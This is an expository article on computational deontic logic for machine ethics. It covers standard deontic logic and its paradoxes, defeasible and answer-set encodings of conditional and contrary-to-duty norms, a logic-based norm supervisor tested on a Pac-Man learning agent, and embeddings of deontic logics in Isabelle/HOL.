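# Computational deontic logic for machine ethics and the encoding of utilitarian constraints on robots

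## What deontic logic says and what a machine can check in it

Deontic logic is the branch of logic that studies inferences involving obligation, permission and prohibition, which are expressed by words such as "ought", "may" and "must not". The name comes from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding". According to *Deontic Logic* (Hilpinen and McNamara, 2012), fourteenth-century philosophers already treated these notions as related to necessity and possibility, but symbolic deontic logic became an active field only with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in the early 1950s. Computational deontic logic implements these systems in programs that can prove, refute or check claims about what a person or machine ought to do.

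One field that took up the idea is machine ethics, in which AI researchers and ethicists work on making machines behave acceptably toward their users and perhaps toward other machines. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) argued that the field needs machines that represent ethical principles explicitly. Deontic logic is a language for stating such principles, with obligation and permission built in. *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that robots in places such as hospitals should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans.

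They gave three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state their theories in declarative sentences and argue from them, logic has a long record of success in computer science, and a proof can justify trust in a robot better than trials can. A robot can pass every trial and still fail on the next case, whereas a proof covers all the cases that its premises cover. The third reason is the strongest, but a proof about a hospital robot applies to the real ward only if the axioms describe the ward correctly, which people have to check by looking and testing. The remaining risk is that the axioms are wrong, and it is easier to inspect there.

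### Three notions from one

Write Op for "it is obligatory that p", where p is any statement, for instance "the robot records the dose". With ¬ for "not", permission (P) and prohibition (F) need no new ingredients:

- Pp means ¬O¬p: p is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fp means O¬p: p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory.

One could equally start from permission and define Op as ¬P¬p, or start from prohibition and define Op as F¬p. A statement is optional if neither it nor its negation is obligatory. If obligations never conflict, every statement is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden.

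Permission in this sense is only the absence of a contrary obligation, so a robot that has to prove an action permissible must prove that no such obligation exists. If the hospital's code contains no rule that bears on opening a window, the robot can prove neither that opening it is forbidden nor that it is permitted, because the absence of a rule does not prove that there is no obligation to keep it shut. A robot that acts only on proven permissions will then leave the window shut, while one that refrains only from proven prohibitions may open it. The designer has to choose one of these policies or add axioms that settle such cases.

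### The standard system

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the system against which logicians usually compare the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it as ordinary propositional logic, including the rule that p and "if p then q" together yield q, with three additions (→ stands for "if … then"):

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
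- Op → ¬O¬p. Obligations do not conflict.
- If p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem.

The last of these makes every logical truth obligatory, so it ought to be the case that it is raining or not raining. Few people defend this on its merits. Logicians keep the rule mostly because it makes SDL a normal modal logic, and normal modal logics are well understood. Despite the word "standard" in SDL's name, Hilpinen and McNamara think that most researchers reject at least one of its theorems on some common reading of O.

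Deontic logic defines the truth of its formulas using possible worlds. A model consists of a set of worlds, a relation that links each world to its ideal alternatives (the worlds where everything obligatory in the original world holds), and a record of which basic statements are true in each world. Op is true at a world if p is true at all of that world's ideal alternatives, and Pp is true if p is true at at least one of them.

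Every world must have at least one ideal alternative. If a world had none, Op and O¬p would both be true there, because there would be no ideal alternative where p or ¬p was false. The condition makes the second axiom hold in every model, because if p is true at all of a world's ideal alternatives and there is at least one, ¬p cannot also be true at all of them. *Deontic Logic* (McNamara, 2006) states that the theorems of SDL are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such model.

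### Why "obligatory p" must not imply p

The logic of necessity usually includes the principle that whatever is necessary is true. The counterpart for obligation would be Op → p, which a model with two worlds refutes. Let world 2 be the only ideal alternative both to world 1 and to itself, and let p be true in world 2 and false in world 1. At world 1, Op is true because p holds at world 2, but p is false. So Op → p fails at world 1 and cannot be proved in SDL.

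If p is "the robot records the dose", world 1 is a ward where the robot failed to record it. In a logic with Op → p as a theorem, "it ought to record the dose and does not" would be a contradiction, so the logic could not describe that ward. The first symbolic deontic logic, which Ernst Mally published in 1926, has this problem because one can prove in it that what ought to be the case and what is the case are equivalent. The two-world model also refutes the principle that whatever happens is permitted, because in world 1 the dose goes unrecorded and that is forbidden there.

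The refutation works because world 1 is not among its own ideal alternatives. World 2 is among its own, so the model does not refute the weaker principle that it ought to be the case that obligations are fulfilled, O(Op → p). McNamara refutes this principle with a chain of three worlds. The first world's only ideal alternative is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is itself. The proposition p is false in the second world and true in the third, so in the second world p is obligatory but false. Since the second world is the only ideal alternative to the first, O(Op → p) is false at the first. Many logicians still find the principle plausible, and those who want it have to add it to SDL as an axiom.

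### What a program can do with this

Suppose a hospital robot's code has two rules. The robot ought to give the drug (Og), and it ought to be that if the robot gives the drug, it records the dose (O(g → r)). A program can do three different jobs with rules like these.

A theorem prover takes premises and a conclusion and searches for a proof. In the method of Bringsjord and colleagues, the premises have three parts: the formalised ethical code, general truths (for example, that if moment a is later than b and b is later than c, then a is later than c), and facts about the particular place, such as the hospital's floor plan. If the search succeeds, the program returns the proof, which anyone can check without trusting the program. For the robot's code, the proof of Or takes two steps. The first axiom of SDL turns O(g → r) into Og → Or, and Og then yields Or. If the search fails, the conclusion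 may not follow, or the program may have needed more time. For richer logics, such as those with "all" and "some", no program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows.

A model finder takes the same input and searches for a countermodel, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, the two-world model, with g and r both true in world 2 and both false in world 1, shows that r does not follow from the code, so the code does not guarantee that the robot will in fact record the dose. A single countermodel is enough to rule out a proof. The designer can also examine the situation it describes and decide whether the code should have excluded it. In SDL, every formula that is not a theorem has a countermodel, so there is always either a proof or a countermodel to find.

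In model checking, the program takes one model, usually of a system engineers have designed, together with a formula and a starting state, and returns whether the formula is true there. To evaluate Or at world 1, it lists the ideal alternatives to world 1 and checks whether r is true in each. It does not need axioms or search for a proof, and it always reaches an answer if the model is finite. The answer applies only to that model, whereas a proven conclusion holds in every model of the premises. If the engineers left out a state that the real system can enter, the check does not cover it.

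Only the last of these tasks requires someone to specify in advance which worlds are ideal. With a prover, the code specifies them indirectly by ruling out the models in which its rules are false.

### Ross's paradox

A correct proof in SDL can still end in a conclusion that sounds wrong. The best-known case goes back to Alf Ross in 1941. If you ought to post a letter, it follows in SDL that you ought to post it or burn it.

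Let m be "you post the letter" and b "you burn it", with ∨ for "or". The formula m → (m ∨ b) is a truth of propositional logic, so by the third addition above it is obligatory: O(m → (m ∨ b)). The first axiom then gives Om → O(m ∨ b). The same steps lead from Op to Oq whenever q follows logically from p, a property that logicians call closure under logical consequence. Om → O(m ∨ b) has no countermodel in the semantics, because if you post the letter in every ideal world, then in every ideal world you post it or burn it.

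The inference sounds wrong because a person who burns the letter could claim to have fulfilled at least one obligation. Some logicians think the puzzle rests on a confusion, or that the inference is valid and merely odd to say aloud, since nobody who knows that the letter ought to be posted would bother with the weaker statement. Others, among them Frank Jackson and Lou Goble, have built logics without closure. This makes it harder to write codes for machines, because "it ought to give the drug and record the dose" no longer yields "it ought to record the dose" unless the designer adds a special rule for that step.

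The letter example is a fairly mild problem for a robot. Burning the letter satisfies O(m ∨ b) but violates Om, so a program that must satisfy all its obligations together will not burn it. A program that treats each derived obligation as a separate task is more dangerous, because it could burn the letter to satisfy O(m ∨ b).

Closure has a second, worse consequence. Suppose Jones ought to help Smith, whom someone has robbed. If this is written as an obligation that both Jones helps Smith and someone has robbed Smith, closure implies that someone ought to have robbed Smith. If the code also forbids robbery, it contradicts itself, and a prover can then derive anything from it. Hilpinen and McNamara trace this kind of example to around 1200, when Stephen Langton observed that a man who wills to visit his sick father does not will his father to be sick. Several logicians reply that the translation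 is wrong and that the duty to help is conditional on the robbery. That seems right, but SDL has no adequate way to express a conditional duty.

### From better outcomes to obligations

In the examples so far, a person wrote down the obligations. Act utilitarianism is a theory of where obligations come from. It holds that an agent ought to do the act whose consequences contain the most well-being overall. *Deontic Logic and Ethics* (Nair 2021) gives the general form of such theories: an agent ought to do x if and only if the outcome of doing x is better than the outcome of refraining. The outcome of an act is the possible world that would come about if the agent did it.

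Such a theory combines a ranking of outcomes, perhaps with numbers attached, and a rule that turns the ranking into obligations. The two are easily confused. A ranking comes in degrees, while an obligation either holds or does not, and an agent can violate only the obligation. Bringsjord and colleagues similarly say that utilitarians may well express the value of a state of affairs as a number, but that a claim about what one ought to do is a declarative statement, which people defend by argument.

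One version of SDL includes both parts. It ranks all worlds from best to worst and treats the best ones as the ideal alternatives, so p is obligatory if it holds in every best world. Hilpinen and McNamara note the affinity with utilitarianism. The construction requires a best world, which might not exist if there were always a better one, but this problem can't arise in a program that ranks a finite list of outcomes.

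An example from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, which Nair discusses, shows that the second part can change the answer. A man is invited to a former girlfriend's wedding. The best outcome is that he goes and behaves himself (call it 10), the next best is that he stays away (5), and the worst is that he goes and misbehaves (0). He is able to behave, but he would in fact misbehave if he went. He ought to accept under the best-worlds rule, because he accepts in the best world. It is false that he ought to accept under Nair's formula, because accepting would lead to 0 and declining to 5. Philosophers call the first answer possibilism and the second actualism, and both use the same numbers.

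The disagreement also affects the logic. Under Nair's formula, the man ought to accept-and-behave, because that act would lead to 10, but it is not the case that he ought to accept. This violates closure, the principle that also causes Ross's paradox. Some philosophers conclude that a proper deontic logic should stay neutral between ethical theories and drop closure. Nair disagrees and holds that logic and ethics should be judged by the same body of evidence. Either way, a designer who adopts SDL has already rejected actualism, whatever utilities the robot is later given.

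The best-worlds rule also uses only the top of the ranking. If three outcomes have the values 10, 9.9 and 0, only the first is ideal, and an act that leads to 9.9 is as forbidden as one that leads to 0. The rule therefore leaves no room for acts beyond the call of duty, which is a familiar objection to act utilitarianism. The objection is weaker if O means "ought" rather than "must", since in ordinary English, as Nair remarks, "ought" tends to mark what is optimal and "must" what is required.

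The rule also doesn't specify who is to act. Stit logic, a logic of agents who "see to it that" something holds, fills that gap. The rule also gives no guidance to an agent who has already missed the best outcome and has to choose between 9.9 and 0. The lower ranks matter a great deal at that point, and Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox, about duties that arise from a violation, showed that SDL cannot express what such an agent ought to do.

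## Rules with exceptions and duties that follow a violation

Chisholm's paradox consists of four sentences that are consistent in English but contradict each other in SDL. Bringsjord and colleagues set it in a hospital, in a situation they would bet has really occurred. The surgeon Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient he will. Jones does not operate.

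### The contradiction, line by line

Let s be "Jones operates" and t "Jones tells the patient that he will". The first four lines are the premises.

1. Os
2. O(s → t)
3. ¬s → O¬t
4. ¬s
5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by the first axiom of SDL
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4
8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by the axiom that obligations do not conflict

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. Line 6 derives a duty from another duty (deontic detachment), while line 7 derives a duty from a fact (factual detachment). People often use both kinds of inference.

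Premises 2 and 3 have the O in different places. Writing them the same way removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the hospital's rules redundant. If premise 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, because propositional logic counts a conditional as true whenever its "if" part is false. The opposite rule, s → O¬t, follows for the same reason. If premise 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t) instead, it follows from line 1 by closure, and so does O(¬s → t).

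A prover can derive anything from a contradiction, so a robot that may do whatever it can prove permissible could now prove that it may do anything. Bringsjord and colleagues also require robots to perform all their obligatory actions, except in cases of ties or conflicts, but they admit that their requirements don't cover situations where something has already gone wrong. Even if robots never fail in their duties, the people they work with will, and Bringsjord and colleagues list this first among the threats to their method. After Jones has failed to operate, a robot on the ward still has to work out what to do about the patient. Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023), who edited the conference volume *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, complain that the machine ethics literature seems to have overlooked such paradoxes.

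### Ranking the worlds under a condition

One repair replaces the conditional inside SDL with a new operator, O(q/p), which means "given p, q is obligatory". It uses a ranking of worlds, as the best-worlds rule does. O(q/p) is true if, among the worlds where p is true, q holds in all the best ones. An unconditional obligation Oq is the case where all worlds are considered.

Four kinds of world matter in the surgery case, and this ranking fits the three rules:

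1. Jones operates and tells the patient.
2. Jones operates without telling the patient.
3. Jones does neither.
4. Jones tells the patient but does not operate.

The best world overall is the first, so Os is true. Among the worlds where he operates, the first is again the best, so O(t/s) is true. Among the worlds where he does not, the third is best, so O(¬t/¬s) is true. The fact that Jones does not operate puts the actual world in one of the last two groups and makes none of these statements false. (The rules leave the order of the second and third groups open, though the patient would presumably care about it.)

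Using this ranking means giving up factual detachment. The fact ¬s and the conditional obligation O(¬t/¬s) together do not yield O¬t, and Ot is still true because Jones tells the patient in the best world. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) call this a weakness of logics based on such rankings. A robot could avoid the problem by always working out what is obligatory given everything that is now settled. But if Jones could still be persuaded to operate, ¬s is not settled and the robot should not plan around it. The designer has to specify when a failure has become final, because the ranking does not determine this.

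Exceptions cause a different problem. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use a well-known example about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The duty to have a white fence follows a violation, and the ranking handles it just as it handled Jones's silence. The seaside rule is an exception, and it leads the ranking to the absurd result that the cottage ought not to be by the sea. The permission requires a fence in at least one of the best seaside worlds. But if any of the best worlds overall had a cottage by the sea, the best seaside worlds would all be among the best worlds overall, where there is no fence. So no best world has a cottage by the sea.

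A designer can avoid this by writing the exception into the first rule ("if the cottage is not by the sea, there must be no fence"), but this becomes tedious when a rule has many exceptions. Conditional logics of this kind can run on computers, for instance in the general-purpose theorem prover Isabelle/HOL.

### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible logics let further information overturn a conclusion, so exceptions can be written as separate rules. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, uses a version in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a priority relation between rules. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions. A defeasible rule (⇒) yields its conclusion unless there is a good enough argument against it. A defeater (⇝) only blocks the opposite conclusion, and designers use it to write explicit permissions.

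To prove Op, the reasoner first needs a strict or defeasible rule for Op whose conditions hold. It then checks that every rule for the opposite, O¬p, either has a condition that fails or is overridden by an applicable rule for Op with higher priority. If two defeasible rules conflict and neither has priority, the reasoner proves neither conclusion, but the rest of the robot's code is unaffected.

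Here is the surgery case as a rule base:

```
r1:      ⇒ O s
r2:  s   ⇒ O t
r3:  ¬s  ⇒ O ¬t
fact:  ¬s
```

Rule r1 has no conditions and no opposing rule, so the reasoner concludes Os. It discards r2 because s does not hold. The condition of r3 does hold, and its only opposing rule is the discarded r2, so the reasoner concludes O¬t. The output contains Os, O¬t and the fact ¬s, which means that Jones has violated the duty to operate and now has a duty not to tell. If the designer had instead given r2 the condition Os, so that the duty to operate triggered the duty to tell, r2 and r3 would both apply and block each other. The designer would then have to give r3 priority for the reasoner to conclude O¬t.

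The cottage needs a little more care:

```
f1:                ⇒ O ¬fence
f2:  O¬fence, fence ⇒ O white
f3:  sea           ⇝ O fence
```

If there is a fence inland, f1 yields O¬fence, the fence violates that obligation, and f2 then requires white paint. By the sea, f3 blocks f1, so O¬fence is no longer provable, f2 does not apply, and the fence may be any colour. If f2's only condition were "fence", seaside fences would have to be white too. A duty that compensates for a violation should therefore have both the obligation and its breach as conditions. Some versions of the logic have a notation for this, a chain of duties in which each comes into force when the one before it is violated.

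Rules in this language can combine only simple statements, their negations and obligations about them, so they cannot express an obligation to do "A or B". This restriction keeps the time needed to compute all conclusions proportional to the size of the theory. The reasoner also returns a definite result when an obligation is not provable. If a hospital robot has no rule about windows, it can therefore establish that none of its rules forbids opening one, and a designer can count that as a weak permission.

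### Obligations as constraints in answer set programming

Answer set programming (ASP) is a form of logic programming. The programmer writes rules, and a solver returns the answer sets, which are sets of statements that satisfy every rule and contain nothing the rules don't support. ASP has two negations. Strong negation, `-p`, holds when the program establishes that p is false. Default negation, `not p`, holds when the program fails to establish p. If the program contains nothing about p, only `not p` holds. A line that begins with `:-` is a constraint, which removes every answer set in which everything after the `:-` holds.

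Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, write the obligation Op as the constraint `:- not p`, which removes every answer set without p. Taken alone, this can't describe Jones. The constraint `:- not s` and the fact `-s` together leave no answer set at all. So they give the obligation a condition under which it lapses. Their program for Chisholm's paradox, rewritten for the surgery case, is:

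```
ignore :- not s, not ignore.
ignore :- -s.
:- s, not t.
:- -s, not -t.
-s.
```

The first line is deliberately circular. It acts as a constraint that requires `s` unless another rule establishes `ignore`, which the second line does when Jones does not operate. If the solver may choose freely between `t` and `-t`, the only answer set contains `-s` and `-t`, which is the correct result. But deleting the last line and letting the solver also choose between `s` and `-s` produces two answer sets. Jones operates and tells in one and does neither in the other, and nothing marks the first as better. The duty to operate lapses exactly when Jones violates it, so it excludes only answer sets that leave open whether he operated.

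Gupta and colleagues do better in a longer example about a borrowed car, where the duty to return the car lapses only if the car is a wreck, and this duty does exclude something. But if the borrower keeps the car, the program again has no answer set. Their translation also turns O(s → t) and s → Ot into the same constraint, which removes the distinction that produced the paradox in SDL.

Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints, which an answer set may break at a price. In their notation `:~` opens a weak constraint, and the brackets hold a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first, then at the next. All their programs share a core with three features. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The agent does whatever an answer set makes obligatory and avoids whatever it makes forbidden. Each obligation or prohibition costs one unit at level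 1, so that none arises without a reason. The surgery case needs four more lines, plus declarations that s and t are actions:

```
:~ -O(s). [1:3]
:~ Do(s), -O(t). [1:2]
:~ -Do(s), -F(t). [1:2]
-Do(s).
```

Since Jones does not operate, no answer set can contain O(s), and every answer set incurs a penalty of 1 at level 3. The solver can avoid a penalty at level 2 by making it forbidden to tell the patient, which adds a penalty of 1 at the lower-priority level 1. Without the last line, the best answer set is the one where Jones operates and tells, so the original duty still holds. This improves on the plain constraints, but the violated duty is still missing from the answer set and only the penalty records it, whereas the defeasible rule base listed it explicitly.

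Hatschka and colleagues say that complex sets of norms can require large programs. They also find it awkward to encode duties to maintain a condition. For example, the duty to see to it that a child stays dry may require keeping the child indoors before it rains, and the program has to spell out such steps. The method also gives every obligation a weight and a level, so any two can be compared, which may be wrong for some sets of norms.

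### A supervisor for a learning agent

Neufeld and colleagues tested defeasible deontic logic on an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tried actions and kept to those that brought the most reward. The agent plays the arcade game Pac-Man in a maze with 97 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. It gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for eating them all, and loses 1 point per time step and 500 if a ghost catches it. Two "power pellets" make the ghosts temporarily edible, and eating a ghost then earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, which the agent has learned to do for reward.

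The normative supervisor sits between the agent's perception and its learned policy. At each step it receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and the list of possible moves. Further rules connect the norm to the moves. For example, if an edible ghost is within reach of the cell to the north, the ban on eating it becomes a ban on moving north. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which moves are forbidden, the supervisor removes them, and the policy picks the best remaining move. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor treats each one in turn as obligatory, scores it by subtracting the number of rules this defeats from the number that apply, and passes the highest-scoring moves to the policy.

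A larger study, *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), ran batches of 1,000 games. The "hungry" agent in the table had learned to hunt edible ghosts, and the "safe" agent had learned to avoid all ghosts. The "vegetarian" norm protects only the blue ghost.

| Agent | Norm | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
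|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | none | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Hungry | vegan | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
| Hungry | vegetarian | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Safe | none | 90.5% | 1208.1 | 0.007 / 0.06 |
| Safe | vegan | 91.4% | 1216.7 | 0.005 / 0.015 |

The supervisor cut the number of ghosts the hungry agent ate in 1,000 games from about 1,740 to 43. The agent won as often as before, and most of the 398 points it lost per game were points for ghosts it no longer ate. In 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues had trained an agent to follow the vegan norm without any logic, and it ate about 30 ghosts per 1,000 games. So the logic did not produce better behaviour on this one norm. Its advantage is that a designer can change the norms without retraining the agent and can read in a log which rule led to which verdict.

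The reasons for the remaining violations were also visible in the log. Neufeld and colleagues prove that the vegan agent has no compliant move in only two kinds of position, when it has a ghost on either side and when it is in a dead end. A third case, which the proof does not cover, arises when Pac-Man and a ghost reach a power pellet together. The game makes the ghost edible after Pac-Man has moved but before it decides who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost although the norm, as written, never forbade the move. The axioms described the game slightly inaccurately, even though the maze had only 20 by 11 cells.

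Filtering works badly when the norm forbids something the policy depends on. In one test the researchers also forbade the hungry agent to eat the power pellets. It never ate a ghost, but it won only 13.9 percent of its games, partly because the policy did not account for the ban. The policy kept steering toward the pellet, the supervisor kept removing that move, and the second-best move was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived.

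They also tried a duty that follows a violation, which requires Pac-Man to be standing still if he eats a ghost. They worked through one recorded position where every available move broke the vegan norm. With the extra rule, moving east or west broke two norms and stopping broke only one, so the supervisor recommended stopping. This shows that the mechanism works in a single position, but they did not measure its effect over many games.

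SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to reach its conclusions, with theories that rarely exceeded 50 rules. Choosing a lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds. Hatschka and colleagues rebuilt the supervisor with their ASP encoding, and average running time under the vegan norm fell from 10.1 to 6.7 seconds. Their agent ate 31 ghosts in 1,000 games and the original ate 43, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the vegetarian norm, they report that their agent won 90.6 percent of games and the original won 94 percent, and they suggest that their agent will lose a game rather than eat a ghost. But the 94 percent matches an early run of only 100 games with a less trained agent. The original won 89.3 percent in the 1,000-game run in the table, so their agent probably did not win less often.

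Later work brings the norms into training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) did so in a miniature maze with a single ghost, because its simpler learning method could not handle the full game. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni) called the efficient integration of defeasible deontic logics into learning agents an open problem. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) improved the techniques for learning with the supervisor. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) instead penalised the agent for violations, and its case studies include exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations.

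### Smaller languages and weighted norms

*A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) illustrates Chisholm's paradox with a manager who ought to review a budget. The logic accepts a derived obligation only if its content is consistent with the known facts. Once it is known that she does not review the budget, the logic no longer derives the duty to review it, and therefore no longer derives the duty to submit it for approval. The duty not to submit it remains. This removes the contradiction, but the logic, like the plain ASP constraints, does not record that a duty was violated.

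The logic of Engesser and Ciabattoni keeps an obligation in force after it is violated. The designer lists conditional norms explicitly, and each yields an unconditional obligation or prohibition when its condition is true. For Jones, the norms are "operate", "tell, given that you operate" and "do not tell, given that you do not operate". If Jones does not operate (¬s), the logic yields an obligation to operate and a prohibition on telling. It does not yield an obligation to tell, because it has no deontic detachment.

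The tradeoff is that their language is restricted. Obligations apply only to simple statements and to other norms, so "it ought to give the drug and record the dose" has to be written as two obligations. Ross's paradox can't arise because the language can't express an obligation to post the letter or burn it. The conditions of norms, however, can be any combination of statements, which is more than defeasible rules allow, and can include what an agent believes. Norms can also depend on other norms, as in "smoking is forbidden if drinking is". Without beliefs, checking whether a set of formulas is consistent is exactly as hard as in propositional logic. No known method is fast on every input, whereas SPINdle's running time grows only linearly. But existing solvers for propositional logic are very good in practice.

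An action may be both obligatory and forbidden in this logic without contradiction, so choosing what the agent does requires a further criterion. Engesser and Ciabattoni give each norm a weight and look for the decision with the smallest total weight of violations, which they call a sort of utilitarian perspective. The best decision given the agent's beliefs can differ from the best decision given the facts, for instance if a robot wrongly believes that Jones has already operated. They give conditions under which the two coincide. A program can then quickly translate the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, a standard problem in which some constraints must hold and breaking any of the others adds a penalty, and an existing solver can be used on it. Because the weights are assigned to norms rather than outcomes, breaking the duty to operate adds the same weight whether the patient recovers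 anyway or dies, unless the designer writes a separate norm for each case.

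## Running many deontic logics inside one theorem prover

SPINdle runs only defeasible logic, an answer set solver runs only answer set programs, and the weighted norms of Engesser and Ciabattoni need a MaxSAT solver. A designer who wants to try a hospital's rules in several logics would have to rewrite them for several programs. The designer can instead define the deontic logics inside one prover for a very expressive logic. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, explain this technique, called semantical embedding. It uses higher-order logic (HOL), an extension of ordinary logic in which "all" and "some" can range over properties and functions as well as individual things. The designer states in HOL when a deontic formula is true, and an existing HOL prover can then reason about obligations.

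### Obligation as a statement about all ideal worlds

In ordinary propositional logic, "the robot records the dose" is simply true or false. In the embedding it is a function that takes a world and returns a truth value: true for the worlds where the robot records the dose and false for the others. The notation λw. … stands for the function that gives, for each world w, the truth value of whatever follows the dot. Let R w v mean that v is one of the ideal alternatives to w, and read ∀ as "for every" and ∃ as "there is". SDL then needs five definitions:

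```
¬p        :=  λw. ¬(p w)
p → q     :=  λw. (p w → q w)
O p       :=  λw. ∀v. (R w v → p v)
P p       :=  ¬O¬p
valid p   :=  ∀w. p w
```

In the first three lines, the connectives on the left belong to SDL and those on the right to HOL. The definition of O is SDL's truth condition. The designer also adds the seriality axiom, ∀w. ∃v. R w v, which gives every world at least one ideal alternative.

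The axioms of SDL now follow from the definitions, so nobody has to add them. Take the axiom that obligations do not conflict, Op → ¬O¬p. With the definitions written out, its validity is this statement of HOL:

```
∀w. ( (∀v. (R w v → p v))  →  ¬(∀v. (R w v → ¬(p v))) )
```

The proof is the argument already given for SDL. By seriality, any world w has an ideal alternative v. If Op and O¬p were both true at w, p would be both true and false at v. No step uses a rule about obligation, so a general prover can find the proof.

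Because HOL can also quantify over p, one can prove the converse in the same system. Suppose Op → ¬O¬p is valid for every p, and choose a p that is true at all worlds. Then Op is true at w, so O¬p is false at w, which means w has an ideal alternative where p is true. The axiom therefore holds for every p exactly when R is serial.

Nitpick, a program that searches for finite countermodels, can refute the false principle Op → p. The countermodel needs at least two worlds, because seriality would make a single world its own ideal alternative. In a two-world countermodel, the robot on the ward ought to record the dose but does not. If the designer drops seriality, one world with no ideal alternatives is enough, since every obligation holds there trivially.

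### The LogiKEy framework

Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented LogiKEy, a framework for this kind of work, in 2020. Its bottom layer is HOL. Above that are the deontic logic, then a theory of some domain, such as a hospital's code, and finally particular cases, such as Jones and his patient. A designer can replace the logic and run the same case again, but has to rewrite any rules that use O(q/p) if the new logic lacks it.

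Most LogiKEy work uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof. Its Sledgehammer command sends a conjecture to several external provers and returns a proof for Isabelle to check, while Nitpick looks for countermodels. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2023) found Nitpick's answers easier to use because it describes a countermodel in full, whereas Sledgehammer lists the facts a proof needs without giving a readable derivation. Isabelle was also fast enough, processing their file of 82 problems in under two minutes on a machine with 8 GB of memory.

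Chisholm's paradox is a convenient test for the tools, which confirm the contradiction and the redundant rules already described for SDL. Benzmüller and colleagues report that both rules about telling the patient are redundant in the remaining translation, which uses s → Ot and O(¬s → ¬t).

LogiKEy also includes two logics with conditional obligations. Lennart Åqvist's system E ranks worlds, in the way already described for O(q/p). Writing v ≥ x for "v is at least as good as x", the embedding is:

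```
best p    :=  λv. (p v ∧ ∀x. (p x → v ≥ x))
O(q/p)    :=  λw. ∀v. (best p v → q v)
```

Here a best world is "optimal", meaning at least as good as every other world where p holds. One can instead require it to be "maximal", meaning that no p-world is strictly better. The two differ when some worlds cannot be compared. If p holds only in two incomparable worlds, both are maximal and neither is optimal, so O(q/p) is true for every q under the optimal reading. Sledgehammer proves that obligations under a possible condition cannot conflict if every such condition has a best world, which corresponds to seriality in SDL. Under David Lewis's rule, which does not need best worlds, O(q/p) is true if p holds nowhere, or if there is a world with p and q such that every p-world at least as good as it also has q. Obligations can still conflict under this rule if some worlds cannot be compared, but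 a conflict no longer makes everything obligatory.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones designed the other logic for duties that follow a violation. It distinguishes the actual versions of the present world from a wider range of potential versions and has a separate obligation operator for each. After the doctor Jones has failed to operate, his primary obligation is still to operate, but his actual obligation is not to tell the patient. System E cannot derive this actual obligation as an unconditional duty because it lacks factual detachment.

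A small slip in such definitions can produce a different logic. If someone types R v w instead of R w v in the definition of O, Op and O¬p are both true at world 1 of the two-world ward, because world 1 is not an ideal alternative to any world. Nitpick would expose this slip as soon as someone tested the no-conflict axiom, but tests might miss a subtler one. A faithfulness proof rules out all such slips by showing that a formula is valid in the original logic if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. The translation therefore cannot cause the prover to miss a theorem or to prove a formula that is not one. Logicians have such a proof for system E. It guarantees that the prover's results hold in system E, but the hospital's rules may still be wrong.

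### The mere addition paradox

Parent and Benzmüller used system E to examine an argument about utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being in them. In 1984 Derek Parfit pointed out that, under this ranking, some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the repugnant conclusion. The mere addition paradox contains a single step of the argument, and repeating that step leads to the repugnant conclusion.

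The paradox compares three populations, with numbers added here for illustration. Population A has 100 people at a well-being of 10. Population A+ has the same 100 people and another 100 at 6. Population B has 200 people at 8.5. Three claims about them are plausible:

1. A is better than B. Anyone who denies this would, by the same reasoning, have to deny that A is better than the enormous population.
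2. A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living does not make an outcome worse.
3. B is better than A+, because it has equally many people, a higher average and no inequality.

The totals are 1000, 1600 and 1700, so a total utilitarian rejects claim 1. Anyone else who scores each population with a single number also has to reject at least one claim, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers.

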